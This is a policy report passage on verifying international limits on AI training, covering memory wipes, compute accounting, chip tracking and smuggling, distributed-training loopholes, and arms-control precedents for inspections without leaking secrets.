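Recomputation can confirm that declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could serve users honestly for half the day and train a secret model in the other half. Detecting or preventing this requires other checks, which rely on a large training run's need for communication, memory and computing time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within a group, but each group's link to the outside would be just fast enough for text. Suppose each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, the group needs to send about 0.5 megabytes a second. At 2 bytes per parameter, one update to a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes, which would take 45 days to send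 over this link. In ordinary pretraining, chips exchange such updates every few seconds.

A practical limit might have to be higher because, as Cankaya and colleagues note, services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of formatting. If the chips had to send the formatting too, the link would need to carry 26 megabytes a second. The update would then take 21 hours, which is still far too slow for ordinary pretraining.

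According to the proposal, operators could apply such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. The verifier would need physical access and continuous monitoring, but not the operator's code. The main weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication.

The limit also allows each group of chips to train models by itself. At the speed used in the earlier examples, a group of 128 chips could complete about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. That is below the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, but above its limit for further training of existing models. Many of the small experiments that improve training methods could continue.

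### What is in the memory?

A secret training run has to store its model somewhere. Memory checks are meant to show that machines hold only declared data, or to wipe their memory so that no secret work survives. The verifier can't rely on a machine's own report of what its memory contains, because the operator controls that report.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes Amodo's first tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a very short deadline for each answer. A machine that had kept something else would have to recalculate the missing data, which the method makes too slow:

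value at location n = H(n, values at several earlier locations)

H is a hash function. Each value depends on earlier ones, so rebuilding a missing value can require a long chain of calculations. The chain has to be too long for the machine to finish before the deadline. Amodo's analysis assumed a response time of one millisecond, in which the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes, so the engineers required a chain of at least 65,536.

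The first version of Amodo's wipe overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The engineers estimated from measurements on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of a newer NVIDIA system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours. They expect to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, mainly because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe.

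The operator would have to wipe all connected machines at once, since data could otherwise move from one to another. If the machines were idle for 43 minutes a day, the site would lose 3% of its computing time.

A verifier could also use timed questions to check that a server holds the declared model. A server takes about 100 nanoseconds to read its own working memory, but 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server. In principle, a verifier could tell from the extra delay that the data are on another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference reliably.

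### Accounting for computing time

Compute accounting compares the work that the verifier has confirmed with the work that the chips could have done:

unexplained share = 1 − (chip-hours needed for confirmed work ÷ chip-hours available)

The verifier counts the chips, repeats a sample of the declared work, and uses that sample to estimate how many chip-hours all the declared work needed. If the unexplained share of the available chip-hours is small enough, it leaves no room for a large secret run.

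The difficult part is deciding how efficiently the chips should have worked. Suppose a site's declared work accounts for 70% of its chip-hours. The rest might be waiting time, inefficient software or secret training. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem. Rounding errors might help, because they can reveal the batch size, which strongly affects efficiency.

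A verifier could also give the chips timed calculations. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the verifier sends a chip random tables of numbers to multiply, with the amount of arithmetic matched to the share of the chip's capacity being tested. A chip that was busy with something else should return the result late. But the calculations run on the operator's own hardware and take time away from useful work.

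If 5% of the 100,000-chip cluster's computing time went unexplained for 90 days, it could hide a training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic recommends. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP over that period, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of the cluster's computing time. Power readings leave more than the remaining 3% unexplained, even under the strongest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered.

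### How strict would the checks have to be?

A rough estimate from July 2026 gives three standards, at least one of which verifiers would have to meet to slow training substantially with current algorithms:

- declared work accounts for more than 95% of computation;
- the operator clears the memory of its servers every few minutes;
- recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained.

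Looser checks may not be enough. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating model outputs, which needs little communication between chips, so a cheater could combine a small unexplained share of its declared work with hidden chips elsewhere.

The 95% figure rests on a guess that a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips from intelligence agencies anyway. Below that level, secret work on declared chips would add little to what the state could do with the hidden ones. Under a fixed compute threshold, the required share would instead depend on the size of the site, as in the example, where it is 97%.

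The published results fall well short of the other two standards. The 0.5% margin that Rinberg and colleagues achieved is 50 times too large, and a wipe takes 43 minutes but would have to be done every few minutes. Exact recomputation could in principle bring the unexplained output close to zero, but an operator might still find other ways to get data past the taps.

The estimate's author was at first unsure whether anyone could introduce such strict checks quickly. According to a later note, developing them at short notice was feasible, memory checks and recomputation were probably workable, and prototypes of some checks would probably follow within months.

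The estimate also suggests that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work despite these checks, if such methods exist. That could give governments time to develop better checks, but automated AI research might make the search much shorter.

### Checks built into the chips

None of the checks described so far requires trusting the AI chip. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they have the most direct access to its computations. However, both sides would then have to trust the chip.

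The simplest such feature is attestation. The chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it loaded at startup. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the secret key signed the statement. It is good evidence about the chip if nobody has copied the key, the manufacturer is honest and the software that produces the statement has no serious flaws. Approved startup software can run many different programs, so the chip would also have to log its work after startup.

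A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, and even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA offers a version for AI chips called Confidential Computing. Two states could agree on a program that tests a model, run it in an enclave, and use attestation to show that nobody had changed the program or replaced the model. The result would cover only that enclave, so the operator could still be training something else on other chips.

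Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would go further by giving each AI chip a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. It could also enforce a rule, for example by controlling which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

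According to Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), rival states would have to trust that the devices' design contains no hidden weakness, that the factory follows it, and that the enclosure resists attack. Inspectors could check the factory's work by taking apart a random sample of devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 produced, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one sabotaged device, but they would still have to recognise the sabotage.

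If the two sides couldn't agree on one security processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the processors disagreed. They would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, or several nested enclosures. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one type of flexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of that work still described the flexHEG as a proposed design.

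Existing chips would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state. According to MIRI, the chips' security measures are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's secret key, which would let the attacker sign false statements as if they came from the chip. Aarne and Petrie say that manufacturers design chip security for less dangerous, commercial threats and often compromise on testing to release products sooner. These are expert judgements rather than results of tests against a state's best attackers, but a treaty would need positive evidence that the chips were secure.

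Such evidence may be impossible to obtain for a complex chip. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing its visible layout. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would therefore let each side use its own processors and compare the results. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal to each side.

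Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both built-in and external technical checks until research on these checks has advanced substantially. Using several checks together should make cheating harder because they depend on different equipment.

| Check | What it needs | What it shows | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Declared programs, stored inputs and outputs, and a small trusted cluster | The declared program produced the sampled results | Prototypes for inference, with exact matches on a small model |
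| Network taps | A tap on every link, and physical guards | What data entered and left the monitored servers | Taps are common, but nobody has published a working version for rival states |
| Communication limits | Control of the cables, and continuous monitoring | Groups of chips can't quickly exchange large training updates | Possible with minor changes to existing equipment |
| Memory checks | Access to nearly all memory, and precise timing | Little or no undeclared data remains | Early tests, and still too slow |
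| Compute accounting | A count of the chips, confirmed records, and good estimates of efficiency | Little computing time remains for secret work | Partial methods, with no complete published demonstration |
| Attestation and secure enclaves | Chips and keys that a state can't compromise | Which software a chip loaded, or which program ran in the enclave | On sale, but probably not secure against states |
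| FlexHEGs | A trusted design, supervised factories, and tamper-proof enclosures | Whether a chip follows agreed rules, which the device can also enforce | Proposed designs |

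## Could a large training run take place outside the monitored data centres?

Power meters, network taps and recomputation only work on chips that the verifier knows about. A state could accept all of them at its declared data centres and train a forbidden model elsewhere. To prevent this, a verifier could search for hidden data centres, or track every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre so that too few are left to equip a hidden site.

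### How small a site can a search find?

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as agreements extend to smaller training runs. The cooling equipment that makes a large AI data centre recognisable in satellite images looks ordinary at a small one. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

| H100s at the site | Power | Typical cooling | Other buildings with similar cooling | Largest run in 90 days |
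|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few of the same size | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Very many commercial buildings | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. An intelligence agency might do better, but the limit applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a state tried to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Ten thousand H100s would pass Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

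Electricity records would help little with the smaller sites, because there are so many of them and the state would have to hand over the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

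### Why count chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's catalogue of verification methods, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because the data centres may be too small to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, and several such clusters can train a model together. Another reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80% of their electricity went to other work, so inspectors would visit many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

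The third reason is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A few teams of inspectors could watch all of these sites, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes how such tracking might start. Each state would have 120 days to find its chips and move all but the smallest clusters into declared facilities. It would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

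MIRI's catalogue also favours monitoring the construction of data centres. If a chip count showed that 50,000 chips were missing, inspectors would still have to find them, and finding one hidden site wouldn't rule out others. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. MIRI's catalogue therefore urges governments to start tracking resales now, before there is any treaty.

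### A worked chip balance

Chip accounting comes down to a sum:

chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − retired − declared

Suppose a verifier estimates that a state has made 700,000 AI chips, imported 1.6 million, exported 100,000 and retired 200,000. That leaves 2 million, which matches the number the state has declared. But if the true total is 5% higher, the state has 100,000 undeclared chips, which would be enough for the 90-day run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP computed earlier.

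The numbers are illustrative, but the total and the 5% error are both realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its researchers overestimated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because they forgot to subtract one company's chips from the category "Other". They corrected the estimate in April 2026.

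How small the error must be depends on the run that the verifier wants to rule out. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the 2 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time needs only 3,200, or 0.16%. China would have the same difficulty verifying the United States, on a larger scale. If the United States had 15 million chips, a 5% error would be 750,000 chips.

Public records are much less complete than that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million untraced. That is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

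*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more optimistic. It reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centres are hard to hide and suppliers such as NVIDIA and TSMC keep customer records. The untraced 1.5% of 2 million chips would be 30,000, enough for about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The forecasters think a secret project with such a small share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Their estimate assumes that both governments have already agreed to a joint regime, and nobody has tested it by looking for the chips.

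### Where China's balance is weakest

A verifier drawing up this balance for China today would have trouble with almost every entry. China makes some of its own chips, smugglers bring in others, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

Foreign suppliers have no records of the chips that China makes itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in written testimony to a committee of the US Congress that China is pursuing "a full-stack approach to AI development", which includes chips (Chan 2026). Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger imply that Huawei had sold roughly 950,000 of its 910C chips by August 2026. A 5% error in that figure alone would be almost 50,000 chips.

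Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now, because such factories are too large and complex. It is more likely that a known factory would make more chips than it reports. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting factories to measure their output. Inspectors would have to count finished chips, because they couldn't tell how many chips work from the number of silicon wafers that enter a factory.

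Smuggling introduces a much larger error. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range 13 times the number of chips missing in the example.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have disappeared from legal channels, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Correcting for false allegations and undetected cases raised the total to about 530,000. They then estimated how many sellers there are on China's grey market and how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but both methods depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. For the first, the researchers assumed that investigators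 had detected between 10 and 80% of it.

A few large cases account for most of the allegations. In March 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $2.5 billion of hardware (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that this amounted to about 80,000 chips, although prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but when NVIDIA checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

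Smuggling has continued since then. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through universities and through Southeast Asia. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often as part of large orders for many products. Fifty-six chips make no difference to a frontier run, but an agreement that covers every cluster above 16 H100s would need records detailed enough to find them.

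The Chinese government could find out more about smuggled chips than the American government can. Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal within China, so the government could order owners to register them without threatening anyone with prosecution. But the American verifier would have no reliable import figure to compare with the register, and owners might fear American sanctions.

Computing rented abroad doesn't appear in China's chip balance because the chips are in another country. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around the chip controls by using foreign cloud services. Epoch AI says American rules generally permit this, and leaves it out of its estimate of smuggled chips.

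The country that hosts the chips would have to join the agreement, or at least let the verifier in. Cloud companies would also have to find out who their customers are and what they are training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, warns that a customer could divide a training run among several providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. It compares this with splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Providers would therefore need to share their records with each other or with the verifier.

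### Training across distant sites

The missing chips don't all have to be in one place. Large companies already train models in several data centres joined by fast private links, as Google did with its first Gemini models. Smaller sites might be able to do the same over ordinary internet connections, but this is less certain.

Low-communication methods avoid the need for sites to exchange updates constantly. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of cycles, and then the sites average the changes. If they do this every 20 cycles and compress the data 150-fold, they send a three-thousandth as much data as in ordinary pretraining.

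*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. A secret state project would be distributed, but most of the public evidence comes from decentralised runs. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

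This was the largest published run of its kind as of May 2026, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could do the same amount of computation in under three and a half hours. No public run of this kind has come close to frontier scale.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a larger project would cost. It calculates the useful part of the computation from three losses:

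useful share = η(waiting) × η(compression) × η(averaging)

Each η is the fraction of the computation that remains after one loss. Waiting longer between exchanges wastes 2 to 10%, because the copies drift apart, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging is usually the largest loss, at 10 to 85%, and it grows with the number of copies. Computation is also lost because small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the operator trains a smaller one on more data than is efficient.

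The table gives Rahman's results for a project that keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty and trains for about two years. The second column accounts for the three losses, and the last column also accounts for the limited memory.

| Sites | Useful computation | Cost of the hardware | An efficient run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
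| 34 | 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 625 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4,706 | 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The exemption is a serious loophole in MIRI's treaty, because two exempt sites would be enough to exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. It is much less useful to a state that wants a frontier model. The largest project in the table uses about 75,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks in a single cluster. The distributed project also produces a worse model, and its operator has to staff and supply thousands of sites.

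Rahman chose the two-year duration because MIRI's treaty would stop most progress in chips and algorithms. At today's rates of progress and investment, a run longer than about four and a half months falls behind one that starts later with better technology. A slow secret run would therefore be much less attractive under a looser agreement that let chips and algorithms keep improving.

These results are uncertain for the largest projects, which go far beyond the experiments Rahman used to fit the simulator. Those experiments had at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B did better than several of the assumptions. The estimates cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites, so a state that already had a strong base model could improve it at lower cost.

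Medium-sized sites might be a greater danger than tiny ones. MIRI's catalogue considers a run on 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and suggests that a state would readily accept an overhead of, say, 30%. Together, the sites would hold the 100,000 chips missing from the worked balance, and each would draw less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches become reliable. With 30% more computation, the earlier 90-day run would take 117 days. These sites would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but a rule that exempted everything below 10 megawatts would allow them.

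Lowering the exemption limit would help, but it would mean monitoring many more owners. Rahman would also limit the total memory of the AI chips at an unregistered site to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A project would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The chip balance should also include exempt chips. If 1% of the 2 million chips were legally in exempt clusters, the verifier would have another 20,000 to worry about.

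Some critics think the whole approach will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who argues that AI runs on "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling all such computing. The review itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Rahman's figures support this view for runs of 10^24 FLOP, but they suggest that a verifier who tracks most chips would still have a good chance of noticing a run of 10^26 FLOP.

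### Finding the missing chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. MIRI's catalogue likewise argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Verification would then depend largely on what access a state would refuse.

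The search can start with supplier records, which show who first bought a chip and often where the seller delivered it, but not what happened after a resale. The American government can demand NVIDIA's records, while China would have to share the records of Huawei and its chip factories voluntarily. Bank records can also reveal large purchases. Rahman thinks spending on this scale is easy to notice when private companies do it in a market economy. This helps less when a government buys from its own suppliers.

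Location checks would show where a chip is now. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that responds within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away. This may be enough to tell which country it is in, but not which building. If many chips stopped responding at once, the verifier would know something was wrong. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the responses. Rahman also notes that today's chips lack the feature and that many can't be upgraded.

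*AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the Chip Security Act, an American measure that would build tracking technology into chips. American authorities have reportedly also hidden trackers in some shipments, and resellers in China now look for them, according to The Decoder. China could refuse to put location checks in its own chips and distrust those in American ones. It has already accused NVIDIA of building backdoors into its chips (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). It would be simpler for inspectors to count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave.

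Whistleblowers could reveal both where a hidden site is and what it is for. Relying on them requires no new technology. A project with hundreds of sites would also have more potential informants than one with a single site, because it would need many more technicians, drivers and buyers. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling.

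Such programmes would probably work much better against companies than against governments, which could forbid their staff to travel, treat any contact with the verifier as espionage and refuse to let inspectors interview staff in private. Rahman rates the programmes' effectiveness as high against private groups but low against states, and Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

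To act on a tip or a gap in the records, inspectors still need to identify a building to search. In a challenge inspection, they visit a suspected site at short notice, whether or not the state has declared it. They could find chips, cooling equipment and network links, and a single site might lead them to the rest of a distributed project. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other under the New START treaty, but those covered declared nuclear sites.

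The rules for approving an inspection matter as much as the inspectors' skills. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves approval to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

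Even under that rule, a state could refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, or as a sign of one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The other side would then have grounds to respond without seeing the chips. But a state might have an honest reason to refuse, such as protecting military secrets or a company's most valuable models inside the building.

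## Can a rival be let in to check without learning secrets?

The secrets inside a data centre are hard to separate from the evidence an inspector needs. An inspector checking whether a cluster is training a forbidden model might ask how many chips it has, how busy they are and which program they are running. The answers could also help a rival copy the developer's methods. An inspector who could read the chips' memory or network traffic might even obtain the model's parameters. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that access could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even a list of addresses may be sensitive, because, as *Verification for International AI Governance* points out, an army that depends on AI chips won't want an enemy to know where they all are.

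### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this conflict between transparency and security has blocked many attempts to limit weapons. The inspecting side needs enough access to be confident that it would notice a violation. But if access gives it a large military advantage, it may prefer to exploit that advantage and abandon the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access avoids both problems.

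In their model, state A monitors state B, which could arm in secret. Slightly simplified, B keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value the agreement creates compared with an arms race. It is the most that A can offer B for compliance, and B loses it if A finds out.
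- G is what B gains from success, compared with being punished.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The left side is B's expected loss from discovery, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, A needs at least a 44% chance of detection in each period. If the most access B can safely allow gives A only a 30% chance of detection, no agreement is possible. If G rises to 80, A needs 67%. Governments that expect a lead in AI to be decisive would therefore demand more intrusive inspections than those that expect little from it.

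Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access can make detection certain. This assumption is less reliable for AI, because an inspector standing next to a rack of chips can't see what the chips are calculating.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them after sanctions, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

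The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much spending better inspections would have prevented.

### From the 1963 test ban to the 1988 experiment

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Daley considers both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance.

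This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's argument fairly well, but the fear of spying may not have been decisive. Both governments were willing to accept some inspections, and they also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

Better instruments can reduce the need for access. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began Project Vela, which funded work on detecting nuclear explosions from a distance, including seismic research on underground tests. Amodo cites it as a model for AI verification. According to the US National Academies, American seismic monitoring and satellite sensors improved substantially in the decade after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground tests.

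But measuring the size of an explosion is harder than detecting it. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that remote instruments couldn't show for certain whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The dispute held up ratification for years. Similarly, a power meter at a data centre may detect training without showing whether the run exceeds a compute threshold.

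To settle the dispute, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. *Test ban compliance* describes how they buried a cable about 15 metres from the hole containing the bomb and measured the explosion's size by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviets preferred to measure tremors from many miles away.

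The American method required unusual access to a rival's weapons site. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows American airmen securing 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The Soviets also let the Americans bring their own drilling rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

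Both sides accepted this because the access was reciprocal and they had agreed in advance on what to measure. Each team also brought its own equipment, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* notes, so neither had to trust the other's readings. The Nevada explosion was also conducted only to demonstrate the monitors, which probably left visitors with less to spy on than a routine weapons test. The experiment led to agreement on verification, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

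That last condition weakens the precedent. In September 1988 the US government said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). But it was promoting its own method, and an explosion staged for visitors is an easy test of whether routine access is safe.

Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a harder case, a factory that also made permitted missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet visitors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. They later proposed limiting access to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans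 knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### Where data centres differ

Unlike a nuclear test site, which belongs to a government and has one main purpose, a data centre usually belongs to a company, and the same chips may serve customers, run research experiments and do military work. The company could object to foreign inspectors even if its government had agreed to them, and so could its customers.

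Limits on civilian technology have a poor record. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would reveal how weak its defences were. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how civilian uses affect arms control, compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley uses this comparison to place AI clusters somewhere between the two, since they are large and visible but have many uses.

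Software is also much easier to steal than a bomb. A Soviet technician in Nevada might have learned something about American weapons, but the Soviet Union would still have had to build its own. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, and even a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive.

Finally, training lasts for months, unlike a test explosion, which is over in an instant, so the instruments have to keep recording. Daley warns that even brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable its chips are. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. He expects operators to respond by restricting access, which would leave the other side less certain. That side might then demand more access, which would make the operators still more worried about spying.

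### Who would have to trust whom?

The proposed remedies all limit what leaves the data centre, but each requires trust in different people and equipment.

| Remedy | What the verifier receives | What the operator must trust | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruments | A narrow measurement, such as total power | The instrument records and sends nothing else | The operator has not altered or bypassed the instrument |
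| Data that stay on site | Hashes and the results of checks | The checking machines don't leak data | The operator has not tampered with the machines in its own building |
| A jointly built data centre | A yes or no | Neither the verifier nor the host country can extract the data | The records are complete, and the site keeps its tests secret |
| Neutral inspectors | A yes or no | The inspectors will keep quiet afterwards | The inspectors are competent and impartial |

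*Verification for International AI Governance* also describes simple, separate devices as more promising instruments than new features inside AI chips. The two sides could even build these devices jointly, using older technology. If they can't agree on one network device, each could install its own. Both devices would calculate the same hashes, but only the operator's would keep the underlying data. A third device from a neutral supplier could alert everyone if the hashes didn't match.

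How much a rival could learn also depends on what is measured. A meter outside the site records one total for thousands of chips. At 20 readings a second and two bytes per reading, it produces 40 bytes a second. At that rate, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model would take about 1,600 years, even if a spy could make every byte carry part of it. By contrast, a recording of the data centre's internal traffic could contain all the parameters as soon as the operator loaded the model onto its chips. It could also contain customers' requests and the developer's training data.

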